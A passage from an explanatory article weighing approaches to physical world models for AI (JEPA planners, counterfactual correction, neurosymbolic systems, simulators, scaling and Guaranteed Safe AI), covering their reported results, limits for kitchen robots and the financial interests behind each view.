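People also did much of the planning. For the last two tasks, they supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task needed almost five minutes of planning. GPT-6 Astra later picked up and placed objects in nearly every trial without this kind of planner, though the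 set-ups were too different for a fair comparison.

### Longer plans and missing details

Longer plans are harder because small prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. A robot with ten possible moves at each step has ten billion possible ten-step plans.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, divide prediction and planning among several levels. The top level predicts furthest ahead, in the least detail, and makes a coarse plan for reaching the goal. The first state in that plan becomes the goal of the level below, and the lowest level chooses the movements. In a simulated maze, this raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% with one level to 73% with three, and used less computing power. The three-level system did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.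 Planning also still takes a lot of computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes the standard method as trying between 25 and 800 sequences of actions at each level and adjusting them up to 90 times, and proposes a network that suggests good sequences straight away.

The higher levels tend to drop whatever they can't predict far ahead. In the maze, they kept the robot's location but lost the position of its legs, which is sensible for finding a route. In another simulation, they gradually lost track of a second object that occasionally jumped to a random place. That object didn't matter to the task, but they might also lose track of something that does matter and is hard to predict, such as a toddler in a kitchen. The lowest level would still represent the toddler, but its goals would come from higher levels that might not represent the toddler at all.

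Zhang and colleagues then trained the system on real robot recordings from many rooms. Its first version represented the room but left out the robot, because a room is easier to predict than a moving arm, and its plans were useless. They fixed this by also training the network to predict which action had led from one state to the next. Its plans then resembled the human operators' movements more closely, but Zhang and colleagues compared them only with recordings. They say the next step is to try the method on a physical robot.

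*Do-JEPA* (2026) describes a problem that could be harder to notice. A planner has to predict how different actions would change the outcome, but the network learns only what happened next in its recordings. It can predict the recordings well while attributing an outcome to the wrong cause, so a low prediction error wouldn't reveal the mistake. For example, if operators always stopped the arm just before closing the gripper, a network might learn that stopping the arm picks up the cup.

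LeCun's design has an advantage for trust because the system predicts the result of an action before taking it. It can then reject actions with unacceptable predicted results, and people can compare its predictions with what happens. But this check depends on accurate predictions. A robot that wrongly predicts a cup will stay upright will not reject the action that knocks it over, and V-JEPA 2 scored only a little above chance on the harder IntPhys 2 test.

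### What would have happened otherwise

After an accident, people want to know whether a different action would have prevented it. *Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, 2026) proves that a model trained on records of what happened cannot determine this by itself when a hidden factor affected the outcome.

Suppose a boat can head east or north, and a hidden current adds anything from 0 to 10 metres to its trip. In one possible world, a current that adds 8 metres to an eastward trip would also have added 8 to a northward one, while in another it would have added only 2. Each current acts on only one actual trip, so the records from the two worlds can look identical, however many trips are recorded. The proof applies to LeCun's own systems as much as to language models, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

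An assumption about physics can fill the gap. If the current pushes the boat about equally whichever way it heads, then

estimate = observed result + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

Suppose the model predicts that heading east moves the boat to (10, 0), 10 metres east, and that heading north moves it to (0, 10). The boat heads east but ends up at (10, −3), because the current has pushed it 3 metres south. Had it headed north, it would have ended up at about

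(10, −3) + (0, 10) − (10, 0) = (0, 7)

In four simulators, predictions with this correction explained 86–96% of the variation in the true alternative results, up from 38–46% without it. In 35–69% of events, the correction also helped the system find, in hindsight, an action that would have reached the goal. A planner that knew the simulator perfectly but had not seen the result found one in 14–23% of events.

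The correction can also make things worse. Suppose there is no current, but a worn motor delivers half its usual power, so the boat heads east and travels only 5 metres. The formula gives

(5, 0) + (0, 10) − (10, 0) = (−5, 10)

or 10 metres north and 5 metres west. The boat would really have gone 5 metres north, so the model's ordinary prediction of 10 metres north was closer. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and found that the correction also fails when objects may or may not touch. Robots in kitchens touch things all the time.

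Infobae suggests using such a model to work out where a car that skidded on a wet road would have ended up if the driver had braked earlier. But the paper lists braking on ice among the cases where the method fails, because ice reduces the effect of the brakes instead of adding a separate push. A wet road probably has a similar effect. People can detect some of these failures from ordinary records but can't use those records to confirm that the assumption holds, so they would need other evidence before using the method to decide who or what was to blame.

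### Marcus's proposal: a model that people can read

Marcus wants systems to keep an explicit record of the world and reason about it with rules. In the car-wash example, a neural network could turn the user's message into entries such as "car: at home" and "user: at home". An ordinary program, with the rule that a car wash can clean only a car that is there, would then test each plan. It would find that walking leaves the car at home, still dirty, while driving takes it to the car wash. The result would be the same whether the car wash was 50 metres or 5 kilometres away. Researchers call systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules in this way neurosymbolic.

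Hybrid systems work best where the rules are exact. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by combining a language model, which suggested lines and points to add, with a program that made logical deductions. Many researchers think this approach has a future. In the AAAI survey, about 60% of respondents expected at least half of the necessary methods to be symbolic, according to The Decoder. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study and works at IBM, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that models will have to "truly understand, not just predict".

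The main objection is that a person or program has to supply the entries and rules. Cyc's staff wrote rules by hand for decades and still didn't cover everyday life. A program that learns rules from data has to discover which objects and properties matter, such as whether a cup is full, hot or slippery. It also needs good data. The formula search that recovered Newton's law from accurate forces produced nonsense when given the forces predicted by Vafa and colleagues' neural network. Language models could write rules much faster than Cyc's staff did, but they might leave out the same hidden constraints they overlook in conversation.

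Errors can also enter before the reasoning starts. If the neural network records a wine glass as a plastic cup, the robot may break the glass even if every later deduction is valid. But an engineer can read the entry afterwards and find the mistake. This is the clearest way Marcus's proposal could make systems more trustworthy as well as more capable. Readable entries would help less if the model grew to millions of them and nobody had time to check them.

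### Simulated worlds to practise in

Other researchers want to build worlds that people and machines can explore. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a text description and lets a user move around in it for a few minutes. World Labs' Marble instead builds a three-dimensional scene that stays the same when the user leaves and returns.

The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi launched PAN 2 in November 2026. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, PAN 2 takes an opening scene and a written action, such as pushing a cup, and produces a video of what might happen next. It first predicts a change in an internal representation, as LeCun's systems do, and then turns the prediction into pictures. Generating the pictures takes more computing power, but it lets people compare the prediction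 with real footage. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, argues that language models lack practical skills, which, like swimming, can't be learned from theory alone.

A simulator could let developers try thousands of situations too dangerous to stage in reality, such as a child stepping out from behind a school bus. It could also give robots more varied practice, and varied routes seem to have helped the taxi network learn its map. But a robot may also learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator gives wet floors too much grip, the robot will learn to move too fast on them.

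The same mistakes would make a simulated safety test misleading. A robot could complete thousands of simulated trials without an accident and still have many in a real kitchen. Motamed and colleagues found that realistic-looking video often gets the physics wrong, so people can't judge a simulator by its appearance. WAM says that PAN 2 did well on tests of physical consistency and of whether objects persist, but it gives no scores.

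### The case for more scaling

The fourth approach keeps the present design. Developers train larger networks on more text, images, video and sound, then use reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They also give the system tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a physics program. *Position* (2026) quotes the claim, from a 2022 paper on Gato, that scaling up data, computing power and network size could produce an agent capable of many tasks.

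*Position* argues that the gains are getting smaller. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used for training. Ten times as much computing power then multiplies the error by

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

which is a reduction of only 11%. But a small reduction in prediction error can come with a large gain in ability, because much of the remaining error may concern exactly the rare, difficult cases.

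Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence for scaling. The test is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve all the games. The best AI score was 0.5% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

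The games test learning from the results of one's own actions, which LeCun regards as a weakness of language models. Their rules are invented, so they don't test everyday physics. But Astra also did much better than earlier OpenAI models at the physical tasks in RoboDojo and on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

However, OpenAI has published little about how it trained Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new methods. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) also objects that language models store a huge collection of special cases and need far more data than people do to learn a task. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games counts against the stronger versions of this objection, although OpenAI may have trained it on similar games.

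More scaling would probably make systems more capable faster than it made them more trustworthy. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy had risen much more than their reliability over two years. A more capable system may also make rarer mistakes, which people have not learned to expect and which take more trials to find.

These approaches could also be combined. TuttoTech describes a system in which a language model interprets the request, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a planner compares the options, and ordinary software carries out the best one. There is already some evidence that such combinations help. The robot model π0.5 did much better when Astra could check and reject its proposed movements than when Astra only told it what to do next.

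### Guaranteed Safe AI

TechSpot reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers the huge investments in scaling misplaced because there was no comparable effort to understand what was going on. Russell also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes three parts for assuring that a system is safe: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

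For a kitchen robot, the specification might require the chance of spilling boiling water on somebody to be below one in a million per day. The world model would cover the kettle, the robot's grip, the people in the room and how they might move. The verifier would try to prove that the robot's behaviour keeps the risk below the limit in every situation the model allows. The robot could be controlled by a neural network that nobody understands, as in Worden's proposal, where an outer layer blocks harmful outputs.

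The usual objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the open world to verify against. Let ε be the risk that the verifier has proved, and δ the probability that the real kitchen differs from the model in a way that matters. Then

real risk ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million but δ is one in 1,000, the guarantee is only about one in 1,000. A model might leave out a cat that jumps onto the worktop, and no proof about the model would reveal the omission. People would have to show that δ is tiny largely by observation, which brings back the problem that rare failures take a very long time to measure.

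The proposal doesn't require a perfect model. A cautious model could assume that anyone in the room might move in any direction at up to running speed. If the robot is still safe under that assumption, the model doesn't need to predict people accurately. But if the robot has to be safe whatever people might do, it may never be allowed to lift the kettle. The robot could also compare the model with what its cameras show and put the kettle down when they disagree, if it notices in time.

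Safety guarantees based on a world model work much better in a closed setting, such as a fenced factory cell with one robot arm and parts of known shapes, because engineers can model it well. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models by how well people can check them, so a readable model of the kind Marcus wants would support a stronger guarantee than a learned simulator. A general household robot doesn't work in a closed setting, so the most important missing advance may be a way to tell when its model no longer fits, however that model was built.

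### Who benefits from each answer

Many of the people in this debate have money at stake. TuttoTech reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to develop JEPA systems, and investors have more reason to fund it if language models are a dead end. World Labs sells a product based on Li's view that AI needs spatial intelligence. The companies that build the leading language models have invested far more in scaling. Fortune (2025) notes that predictions of imminent AGI by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy.

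This is a good reason to prefer evidence that others can check, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. LeCun's colleagues have published detailed papers and code for V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA, which is partly why the models' weaknesses are easy to list. The institute behind PAN 2 has released the model and its training code, so outsiders can run the tests for which WAM gives no scores. The leading language-model companies publish test results and safety reports but disclose much less about their training data and methods, and World Labs has said relatively little about how it trains Marble.

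Outsiders can find out which systems work better without those details. They could give each system the same unfamiliar kitchen, robot and time limit, and have people judge the results without knowing which system produced them. RoboArena already does something like this for robot models. A similar comparison between a scaled language model and a JEPA planner would need enough trials to count rare and serious failures as well as successes.
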